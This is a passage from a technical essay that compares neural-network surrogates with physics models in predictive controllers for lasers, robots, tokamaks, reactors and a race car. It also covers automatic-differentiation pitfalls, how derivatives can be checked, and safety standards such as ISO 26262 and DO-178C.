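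The controller plans five intervals ahead. Forecasting them takes 515 milliseconds with the solver and 0.42 milliseconds with a network of about 114,000 weights, so the network is about 1,200 times faster. A coarser grid would speed up the solver, but probably not enough to match the network. With 1,200 times fewer points, the spacing would be over 0.2 millimetres, too coarse for a beam with a width parameter of 0.1 millimetres.

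| Prediction | Physics | Network | Weights | Break-even weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-car accelerations, one specialist | 44 operations | 17,400 operations | 8,704 | 22 |
| Microwave beam on KSTAR | 10–20 ms | 0.05 ms | 8,280 | 1.7–3.3 million |
| Power grid, 5 seconds ahead | 295 ms | 1.24 ms | 261,000 | 62 million |
| Laser, five intervals ahead | 515 ms | 0.42 ms | 114,000 | 140 million |

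The break-even sizes assume that a network's running time grows in proportion to its weights.

The laser controller is built much like the symbolic ensemble's controller. Halilovic and colleagues rebuilt the trained network layer by layer as a CasADi graph and gave it to IPOPT without generating compiled code. An auditor can trace this network operation by operation, and it is far faster than the heat solver. If IPOPT used the heat solver instead and estimated derivatives by changing each of the five planned powers in turn, every iteration would take six forecasts. An average solve of 16 iterations would then take about 49 seconds, compared with 41 milliseconds with the network.

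That is also much less than the ensemble's half second. The laser network predicts all five intervals in one evaluation, while the car's controller evaluates eight networks at each of 15 steps. Halilovic and colleagues also let IPOPT approximate the second derivatives, because exact ones slowed each round without any benefit they could observe.

Even with the network, the controller can't run in real time, because one solve takes about 331 control intervals. The physics forecast alone takes about 4,000 intervals and the network forecast takes 3.4, but the optimisation takes about a hundred times as long as the network forecast. In the tests, the simulation paused during each solve. Halilovic and colleagues present the controller as an offline design tool and suggest applying several steps of each plan before solving again. With five-step plans, this would reduce the computation at most fivefold,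 to about 66 intervals per step applied. They also suggest longer plans, compiled solvers, and a network that outputs the power directly.

The original network was fast, but it made a dangerous error. It had been trained on smooth paths, and when the laser reversed sharply into steel it had just heated, the network underestimated the temperature by up to 91 kelvin. The plate exceeded its limit by 51 kelvin. Retraining on paths with sharp corners reduced the excess to 1.4 kelvin, and a safety margin of 13 kelvin removed it on all three test paths. The usual accuracy test, average error, did not reveal the improvement. On the path with the reversal, the average error was 13.0 kelvin for the original network and 14.2 kelvin for the retrained one.

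Differentiating the network exactly still gave inaccurate derivatives of the heat equation. An extra watt typically raises the peak temperature by about 7 kelvin, and the network's estimate of this increase was off by 2.8 kelvin on average. The estimate had the right sign at every point tested, which was enough for IPOPT to find workable plans.

### Physics with awkward derivatives

Some physics models are quick to run but slow to differentiate. MuJoCo, a simulator widely used for walking robots, has a planning library that finds slopes by nudging the states and inputs. In *Robust and Efficient MuJoCo-based Model Predictive Control via Web of Affine Spaces Derivatives*, Liang and Rakita (2025) count the simulator calls for one update of a plan as

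$$d_x(T+1) + d_u T + 1$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $d_u$ the number of inputs and $T$ the number of steps. Their walking humanoid has 75 states and inputs in all, so a 50-step plan needs about 3,800 calls.

MuJoCo also supports automatic differentiation, but exact derivatives can mislead a solver when a foot is about to touch the ground. Suppose the floor exerts 100 newtons for each millimetre the foot sinks in. If the foot is 0.1 millimetres above the floor, the exact derivative of the force is zero, so it doesn't show the solver that lowering the foot would produce a force. Lowering the foot by a millimetre produces 90 newtons, which gives an estimated slope of 90 newtons per millimetre. The steps used in practice are much smaller and smooth the contact less.

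Liang and Rakita save time by reusing derivatives from earlier rounds and repeating only some of the nudges used to estimate them. On ten simulated tasks, this made calculating derivatives 1.26 to 2.08 times faster and planning as a whole 1.10 to 1.45 times faster. These figures imply that derivatives had taken roughly 30 to 65 per cent of the planning time. The approximation sometimes made the plans worse. When a four-legged robot walked, the average score that the planner tries to minimise rose by about 43 per cent, although the robot still completed the task.

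An auditor would find these slopes harder to trace than a network's, because each one depends on nudges from several earlier plans. The study includes no neural model of the robots, so it doesn't show whether one would plan faster or handle contact equally well.

### Plasma control on a real machine

Networks already control parts of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, through a software framework called PACMAN. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025) report five experiments in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*. Four used networks that run in 0.2 to 0.8 milliseconds, for tasks such as predicting instabilities. The fifth tested a predictive controller for the plasma's density and rotation. A network takes 4 milliseconds to convert the measurements into about ten learned coordinates in which the dynamics are roughly linear. The solver then needs up to 10 milliseconds, so the controller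 fits into a 20-millisecond cycle. The laser controller has no such linear model to simplify its optimisation.

PACMAN limits the effect of a bad prediction. Its last stage keeps every command between fixed minimum and maximum values, and it sends no command if two controllers disagree. A controller also stops issuing commands if an essential measurement fails a check, though the developers acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous.

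Detailed plasma simulations can take days or months. Hiro Farre-Kaga, one of the developers, says in gHale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026) that machine-learning models are "the only way we have to model the plasma in millisecond times". But some simplified physics codes are nearly that fast. In *Parallelized Real-time Physics Codes for Plasma Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein, Erickson and colleagues (2025) ran TORBEAM for four beams at once in about 20 milliseconds by dividing the work among processor cores, and reduced a stability code's running time to about 100 milliseconds. They argue that physics codes are reliable from the first day of operation because the codes don't extrapolate from training data. The codes' running time is less predictable, though, and one TORBEAM calculation took nearly 40 milliseconds. The KSTAR network does the same arithmetic every time and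 always finished within 0.06 milliseconds.

### When nobody reads the physics code

Replacing the bicycle model with a neural network loses a few equations that an engineer can read. The heat equation is just as short, but the program that solves it repeatedly solves hundreds of thousands of linked equations. Nobody could trace one predicted temperature through that computation by hand, and the network's graph may well be easier to trace.

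The solver still allows checks that the network doesn't. An auditor can refine the grid and see whether the answer settles, or add up the energy. At an average of 14 watts, the laser puts about 0.56 joules into the plate in 0.04 seconds, and the heat stored in the plate plus the heat that has left through the bottom must equal that amount. The network predicts only the peak temperature, so there is no energy total to check. The heat equation also holds at a sharp corner, even if no one has tested one. A company that replaces a large simulator with a network therefore loses little ability to trace individual operations, but it loses physical checks and a reason to trust untested cases.

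Beja-Battais and colleagues keep those advantages by using the network only for a starting guess. Their plan sets the speed of a nuclear reactor's control rods in each of 144 ten-minute periods. The full reactor model simulates a day in about 0.4 seconds, but each round of optimisation takes about a minute, which is consistent with a solver that changes each of the 144 speeds separately. The network is 100 to 500 times faster to evaluate, and a backward pass could give all 144 derivatives with about as much computation as one more evaluation. The method uses the network to search for a good plan in the first 1 to 5 per cent of the time available. The original optimiser then starts from that plan and uses the full reactor model for the rest.

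A reasonably accurate network can't give a very bad starting guess. Suppose it misjudges the cost of any plan by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $J$ be the true cost, $\hat J$ the network's estimate, $u^*$ the best plan and $\hat u$ the plan that looks best to the network. Then

$$J(\hat u) \le \hat J(\hat u)+\varepsilon \le \hat J(u^*)+\varepsilon \le J(u^*)+2\varepsilon$$

so the guess costs at most $2\varepsilon$ more than the best plan. This assumes that the search finds the network's best plan, which isn't guaranteed.

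In tests where the demand for power changed suddenly, the method spent 5 per cent of the time on the network. After five rounds with the full model, the median cost was 91 per cent lower than when the optimiser started from scratch. Reusing the previous plan, the usual shortcut, lowered it by 31 per cent. The network in these tests was a transformer. Two simpler kinds with the same size limit left the median cost about 70 per cent higher than starting from scratch.

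The advantage for an auditor is that the final plan comes from a physics model and solver that the industry already trusts. Beja-Battais and colleagues write that a poor guess can at worst slow the optimiser down, but this is reassuring only if the optimiser has time to recover. After five rounds, 5 per cent of the plans still broke a safety limit, and after ten none did. Ten rounds take about ten minutes, the length of one control step. In the worst run, the plan's cost after 20 rounds was still 70 per cent higher than that of a plan started from scratch.

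The race car would gain little from this arrangement because solving its physics model takes only a few milliseconds. The laser couldn't use it because simulating even one plan takes thousands of control intervals. When the physics is too slow to run during control, engineers can still run it afterwards. In *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2026) used a network to choose the angles and powers of several microwave beams during an experiment, because the version of TORBEAM that predicts the full heating pattern takes about 75 milliseconds per run. They then checked the result with offline ray tracing. Such a check can reveal a faulty network before the next experiment, but it can't stop a bad command in the current one.

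## What a traceable derivative adds to a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. If a controller's model is open to inspection, its developers can show where every derivative in the solver's calculations came from. But they can also check derivatives offline, much as the DIII-D team checked its beam predictions after an experiment. Whether tracing justifies a slower solver depends on what errors occur in the derivatives and which of them tracing would catch.

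### How automatic differentiation goes wrong

Automatic differentiation is exact in theory, but the software that implements it has bugs. *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested four machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch, by computing the same outputs and derivatives in several ways and comparing the results. It found 173 bugs, of which developers confirmed 144, including 107 that involved automatic differentiation. However, the libraries contain many functions, and a specialist needs little more than matrix multiplication, addition and tanh, which PyTorch users run constantly. The tests didn't cover CasADi, so they don't show whether its derivatives are any more reliable.

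Second derivatives bring another hazard, because software often gets them by differentiating a derivative. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) warns of "perturbation confusion", in which a program mixes up the small changes that belong to the inner and outer derivatives. Take this expression at $x=1$:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\left[x\cdot\frac{d}{dy}(x+y)\right]$$

The slope of $x+y$ with respect to $y$ is 1, so the bracket equals $x$ and the answer is 1. A program that treats a change in $x$ as a change in $y$ gets 2 for the inner slope, and then 2 for the answer.

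Rounding can also spoil a derivative when the prediction itself is fine. Johnson, Maxfield and colleagues (2023), in *Software-based Automatic Differentiation is Flawed*, argue that popular libraries apply the chain rule without simplifying the result, and that the errors can grow without limit. Suppose an engineer writes out the sigmoid as $1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x=-800$, $e^{800}$ is too large for the computer and becomes infinity, so the sigmoid comes out as 0, which is right to many decimal places. The chain rule gives its slope as

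$$\frac{e^{-x}}{(1+e^{-x})^2}$$

which becomes infinity divided by infinity, and the program returns an error value. The equivalent formula $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid's value, gives 0.

Some errors would occur even in a tool with no bugs, because these tools differentiate the operations a program actually runs, which may not have the same slope as the function the programmer intended (Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls*). For example, a tyre model might save time by returning zero force whenever the slip angle is exactly zero. Its forces are correct everywhere, but at zero slip the tool differentiates that constant and reports a slope of zero, when the true slope is the tyre's stiffness, $BCD$. A solver planning for a simulated car on a straight road would then calculate that turning the front wheels produces no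 side force. A tyre model that looks up forces in a table without interpolating has the same problem at almost every slip angle.

A symbolic graph would reproduce both mistakes. An engineer reading the bicycle model might well spot the shortcut, but tests at random slip angles would almost certainly miss it, because they would never land on exactly zero. This is a good reason to read a model, but it applies far more to a formula of 44 operations than to a graph of 141,000.

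Networks that use ReLU have a similar weakness. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, give the example

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$$

which is just another way to write $x$, so its slope is 1. PyTorch and TensorFlow take the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, and therefore report a slope of 0 for $f$ at $x=0$. Lee and colleagues prove that a network with a bias (an added constant) in every unit never has this problem when software differentiates it with respect to its weights and biases. That theorem is useful for training, but a solver needs slopes with respect to the inputs. Adding biases to $f$ that happen to equal zero leaves both the function and the wrong slope unchanged.

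The ensemble's specialists avoid this error because tanh is smooth. Lee and colleagues note that earlier work proved automatic differentiation correct everywhere for programs built only from differentiable functions. Rounding and software bugs aside, a specialist's Jacobian should therefore be right even if no one can trace it.

### Checking derivatives before the drive

An engineer can test derivatives by computing them with two unrelated programs. *Rumoca* (2026), which describes a compiler for physical models, does this for a simple flying vehicle. The compiler translates one source model into both CasADi and SymPy, a general algebra package, and the test compares their Jacobians at five random points. Five points would expose a wrong sign or a missing term in most formulas, but not the tyre shortcut, so a careful test would also include special values such as zero slip and zero steering.

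Mathematical proof can go further. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that reverse-mode differentiation is correct for every well-formed computation graph in its system. The proof starts from an identity that links forward and backward passes:

$$w\cdot(Jv) = (J^\top w)\cdot v$$

A forward pass computes $Jv$, the effect on the outputs of changing the inputs by $v$. A backward pass computes $J^\top w$, the effect of each input on a weighted sum of the outputs. If, for instance,

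$$J=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{bmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{bmatrix}1\\2\end{bmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

then $Jv=(4,6)$ and $J^\top w=(2,4)$, and both sides equal 10. An auditor could use the same identity to test any network in any software. The test has a blind spot, because it would still pass if both passes used the same wrong formula for the slope of tanh. The proof closes this gap in a second stage, which shows that the passes compute the true derivative.

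A differentiation tool can also produce a proof with each derivative. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) describes a tool that takes a formula and returns its derivative, a range of inputs where the derivative is valid, and a proof that Lean checks. For $\log(3/x)$ it returns $-1/x$, valid for any $x$ except zero. It handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, in a median of 0.18 seconds each. The stated range is valuable in itself, because an ordinary differentiation tool may return a number at a point where no derivative exists.

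The tool only accepts functions of one variable, so it can't produce a specialist's whole Jacobian. It should be able to handle the tyre formula, which depends on the slip angle alone. But Shahin's proofs concern exact real numbers, so engineers would still have to test the rounded arithmetic in the car. They would also have to show that the car runs the formula Lean checked. Even so, one proof before the drive is better evidence that the derivative rules are correct than a graph that somebody might inspect after a crash.

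### Whether a log would do the same job

Eight separately compiled specialists could supply the same attribution as the symbolic graph if the controller logged their Jacobians and the governor's weights. Each specialist has 15 slopes at each planning step, so eight specialists over 15 steps produce 1,800 slopes, or 1,808 numbers with the eight weights. At 50 plans a second and ten solver rounds per plan, logging every round in double precision would take about 7.2 megabytes per second. Logging only the weights and the networks' inputs would take about 0.3 megabytes per second, and investigators could recompute the slopes later because the specialists are frozen.

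With the larger log, investigators could also detect a memory fault by comparing the logged slopes with recomputed ones. They couldn't do this with a live graph alone, because the same fault could corrupt the numbers computed from it.

What the graph adds is detail inside each specialist. Suppose an auditor wants to know why one network gives a particular slope for yaw acceleration against steering. The chain rule adds up the contributions of every path from the steering input to the yaw output, and with three hidden layers of 64 units there are

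$$64\times64\times64 = 262{,}144$$

such paths. Software can add them up and confirm the total, but it can do that just as well from the saved weights after the drive. A person can't learn much from a quarter of a million products of weights that have no physical meaning.

An experiment could settle whether the extra detail helps. Researchers could plant faults in some of the specialists, for example by training one with the wrong friction, then give one group of auditors the live graph and another the log. They could compare how many faults each group finds and how quickly. A third group could work with an adaptive physics controller, whose friction estimate an engineer can compare with a measurement of the road. Spotorno and colleagues measured the slowdown but didn't run such a test.

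### Correct slopes that don't help

Even a perfectly correct derivative can be a bad guide. Hückelheim and colleagues illustrate this with the average of a cosine wave over a long time $T$:

$$A(\omega)=\frac1T\int_0^T\cos(\omega t)\,dt=\frac{\sin(\omega T)}{\omega T}$$

The oscillation's ups and downs cancel, so the average is close to zero at any frequency $\omega$. With $T=1{,}000$ and $\omega=1$, the average is 0.0008, but its slope with respect to frequency is 0.56. Extrapolating from this slope, raising $\omega$ by 0.1 would raise the average by 0.056, but the average would actually stay below 0.001. The slope is correct, but it reflects a tiny ripple in the average that the solver should ignore.

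A network's predictions can contain ripples of this kind that aren't in the physics. Suppose the prediction error is $0.001\sin(1000x)$. The prediction is never off by more than 0.001, so the network would do very well in an accuracy test, but the slope is off by up to 1. The laser network's inaccurate slopes were a milder case of this problem.

Moore, Lee and Chen (2026) studied this problem on a four-legged robot in *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*. The robot's dynamics change abruptly when its feet hit the ground, and Moore and colleagues found that ordinary networks reproduce these abrupt changes and add roughness of their own, especially where training data are sparse. Their remedy limits how sharply the network's output can change when its inputs change.

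### A smoothness budget for each layer

The method limits each layer separately. In a layer, each unit multiplies its inputs by a row of weights and adds up the results. If a row's weights are 3, −1 and 2, their sizes add up to 6, so changing every input by at most 0.1 can change the sum by at most 0.6. If the layer's limit $c$ is 3, the method halves the row to 1.5, −0.5 and 1, and the largest possible change falls to 0.3. Functions such as tanh never amplify a change, so a network with $L$ layers can amplify one by at most

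$$C = c_1\times c_2\times\dots\times c_L$$

Training adjusts the limits along with the weights, and adds a penalty when $C$ exceeds a chosen budget $c_{\text{ub}}$:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda\max\left(1,\ \frac{C}{c_{\text{ub}}}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The main comparison used a budget of 10,000, which is what four layer limits of 10 multiply to. The budget can be divided unevenly during training, so one layer can respond more sharply than another.

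An earlier method used almost the same penalty but often failed, and Moore and colleagues trace the failure to how it stored the limits. To keep each limit positive, it computed $c=\ln(1+e^\theta)$ and adjusted $\theta$. The effect of $\theta$ on the logarithm of $C$ is then

$$\frac{1-e^{-c}}{c}$$

which is 0.1 for a layer with $c=10$ and 0.95 for one with $c=0.1$. The penalty therefore pushes hardest on layers that are already small. In one network with about 24 million weights, it drove the first layer's limit down to about 0.01, which cut off most of the information entering the network. By the end of training, only 14 per cent of the robot's trials succeeded. Moore and colleagues use $c=e^\theta$ instead, so the effect is 1 for every layer.

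They also replaced the usual squared-error training loss, which gives great weight to the rare, large errors that occur when a foot lands. The new loss, based on the Cauchy distribution, limits the influence of these errors. Both networks in the table below used this loss, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The costs are averages over five simulated 11-second runs in which the controller knew the robot's exact state. A run succeeds if the robot's body and hips never touch the ground.

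| Task | Standard network | Smooth network |
|---|---|---|
| Trotting in place | 2.54 (5 of 5) | 1.87 (5 of 5) |
| Trotting forwards at 1 m/s | 3.86 (5 of 5) | 3.46 (5 of 5) |
| Trotting left at 1 m/s | 256 (0 of 5) | 3.99 (5 of 5) |
| Galloping at 1.5 m/s | 53.3 (0 of 5) | 15.4 (5 of 5) |

The smooth network controlled the robot much better on the hard tasks, even though its average prediction error was 20 per cent higher. An assessor who judged the models by prediction error alone would have picked the wrong one.

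Bad slopes are only part of the explanation. Moore and colleagues repeated the tasks with a sampling planner, which uses no derivatives. With the standard network, the planner completed four of the five gallops, so the slopes were probably the main problem in that task. But it failed all five runs to the left, which suggests that the standard network's predictions were also wrong in ways that the average error didn't reveal. With the smooth network, the sampling planner succeeded in every run of both tasks.

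Stopping the training early also made the standard network smoother. The robot then trotted left successfully in all five runs, but trotted right, the mirror image of the same task, in only three of five. Five runs per task is a small sample, but the smooth network succeeded in all of them, and Moore and colleagues later used the method on a real robot over rough ground.

To diagnose the standard network, they plotted its predictions and their derivatives along a difficult run. The predictions looked reasonable, but the derivatives were jagged. This is good evidence that engineers should record and inspect derivatives. However, the diagnosis required only the derivatives' numerical values, and changing how the network was trained fixed the problem.

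The same plot would be easy to make for the car's specialists. The bicycle model generated their training data, so engineers can compare each specialist's slopes with the exact ones, including in skids. Spotorno and colleagues report errors in the predictions but not in the slopes. Comparing the slopes might help explain why the fully trained networks gained so little from adaptation. The comparison would also fit naturally in a safety case, and it doesn't require a symbolic graph in the car.

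Neither tracing nor smoothing would reveal a mistake that all eight specialists share. For example, the bicycle model omits the load that shifts between the wheels in a turn, so every specialist omits it too. If that omission caused a crash, investigators could use the log to correctly trace the bad slope to certain specialists, but they might then waste time looking for a fault specific to those specialists. Safety engineers call a failure that results from a shared mistake a common-cause failure. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 studies published from 2011 to 2018 and found none that focused on defending against such failures.

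### What safety standards ask for

Spotorno and colleagues justify the symbolic graph partly by saying that ISO 26262 favours transparent models, citing only a 2018 paper about machine learning in automotive software. The claim is partly right, because the standard recommends reviewing the code, analysing how data flow through it, and measuring how much of it the tests have run, and these methods suit software that people can read.

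Checks such as code coverage work less well on a neural network, even an open one. A tanh network has no branches, so a single test runs every operation and achieves full coverage, yet it shows almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs. Keeping the network as a symbolic graph doesn't change this. These checks are informative only when the operations themselves mean something, which is an argument for physical equations.

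ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace each safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it and to the test that verifies it. For example, if the car's planned path must never leave its lane on a wet road, an assessor would want to see which component ensures this and what evidence shows that it works. This differs from tracing a derivative to the calculations that produced it. A record of those calculations could support the safety argument, but the standard doesn't require one.

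Under the standard, whether a development tool such as a code generator needs to be qualified depends on whether a fault in it could introduce a dangerous error and how likely the engineers would be to notice. If they would almost certainly notice, the tool doesn't need to be qualified. Otherwise, they can gather evidence from its past use, assess how its developers built it, test it, or use a tool developed to a safety standard. The standard also recommends running a model and the code generated from it on the same inputs and comparing the results. A manufacturer that compiles its networks could compare the slopes its compiled code produces with an independent calculation. If that comparison were thorough enough, it might remove the need to qualify the code generator.

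Keeping the graph symbolic could make certification harder. A code generator runs before the car leaves the factory, so it counts as a tool. CasADi's interpreter would run in the car, so it would be part of the vehicle's software, and the manufacturer would have to justify a large general-purpose program to the level required for the hazard. Compiled networks that still call PyTorch have the same problem, but a small network compiled to plain C doesn't.

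ISO 26262 provides little guidance on learned components. Zhang and Li concluded in 2019 that IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, couldn't be applied to neural networks because it didn't recommend artificial intelligence. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including training data, safety requirements, testing, monitoring after release and confidence in machine-learning software. Applying it to the ensemble would shift much of the work to showing that the simulated skids represent real ones, which the symbolic graph can't establish.

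Aviation comes closer to requiring structural transparency. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers of the most critical programs have to verify any machine code the compiler adds that they can't trace directly to the source code. The companion document on tools, DO-330, applies when a tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody checks its output by other means, so an independent check can take the place of trust in the tool, as it can with cars.

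The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning, extended in 2024, covers models that finish learning before approval and then stay fixed, which suits frozen specialists. It is less clear how the guidance would treat the governor, which changes the mixture during operation without retraining anything. EASA also separates explanations for the people operating a system from explanations for engineers and investigators, who can work afterwards from recorded data. A replay log would serve the second group without slowing the controller.

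In their review, Zhang and Li call interpretability a crucial need for industry, which gives some support to the demand for openness. They also found that researchers had put little effort into repeatability, which means getting the same result each time a test is run. Frozen networks, logged weights and fixed software versions would improve repeatability.

### Local models as units of evidence

Traceable derivatives are a weaker argument for the ensemble's design than the one in the position paper behind it. The paper's August 2026 version argues that a large model trained on everything has no explicit boundary between the conditions where it works and those where it doesn't. It argues that if a limited set of local models can cover the system's operating conditions, engineers should use those instead and gather evidence for each one within a stated range, then for how they combine.

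The file for a wet-road specialist might give its range as friction between 0.4 and 0.6, speeds up to 3 metres per second and slip angles up to 15 degrees. It would also contain the test results, the largest error found and a proved limit on the slopes within that range. An investigator could check whether the car had used the specialist outside it. Such a file is much more useful than a trace of multiplications, and it works equally well with compiled networks.

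However, the governor takes time to detect a change in the road surface, so the controller may rely on dry-road specialists outside their stated range just after the car reaches a wet patch. A safety case has to cover this interval, which the individual files do not cover.

How much work the files save also depends on how freely the governor mixes specialists. The ensemble can combine any of its eight specialists, giving 255 possible groups, counting single specialists. Each specialist belongs to 128 of these, so replacing one would, in the worst case, affect just over half of them. If the governor used only one specialist at a time, replacing one would mean retesting only that specialist and the switches to and from it. Engineers could reduce retesting for the ensemble by proving limits that hold for every mixture or by forbidding most combinations, though a governor with fewer combinations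 would also adapt less smoothly.

The paper's claims have become more modest. The January 2026 title said that the modular approach "solves the plasticity-stability paradox", the difficulty of adapting to new conditions without losing what already works. The August title says only that engineers should build this kind of assurance from local validity. An earlier version also argued that a weighted average preserves the specialists' certified properties if their safe sets are convex. The revision presents the architecture as a reference design and treats whole-system certification, switching guarantees and experimental validation as separate obligations.

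These changes affect how to read the February timing study, in which Spotorno and colleagues say the slow solver "enables a verified, white-box controller". Nobody had verified the whole controller, and the revised position paper no longer suggests that the architecture alone could provide that verification.

### A fixed model with a good fallback

An earlier version of the position paper would also have placed the ensemble in a part of the system that the safety case doesn't rely on. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and leaves everything else to ordinary quality management. In the proposed design, the specialists and the governor could fall under ordinary quality management, while a simple monitor and a backup controller would meet level D. If the backup can keep the car safe whatever the networks do, the safety case needs very little evidence about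 their derivatives. Most of the evidence would have to concern the monitor, the backup and their independence from the rest of the system.

The same reasoning supports the rival view that one fixed network, or one fixed physics model, would be enough. The objection in the earlier version was that a fixed model would keep triggering the backup whenever conditions changed, making the car safe but useless. That is a reasonable concern about how often the car can operate normally, but it gives no reason to make derivatives traceable. It also assumes that the fixed model adapts badly, whereas a physics model with a friction estimate adapted well on the full-size Lexus.

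Engineers would need an experiment to determine whether the ensemble or a fixed model suits a particular car better. They could drive both designs through the same changes in road conditions, with the same monitor and backup, and record how often each hands control to the backup, how often it does so too late, and how much retesting it needs after an update.
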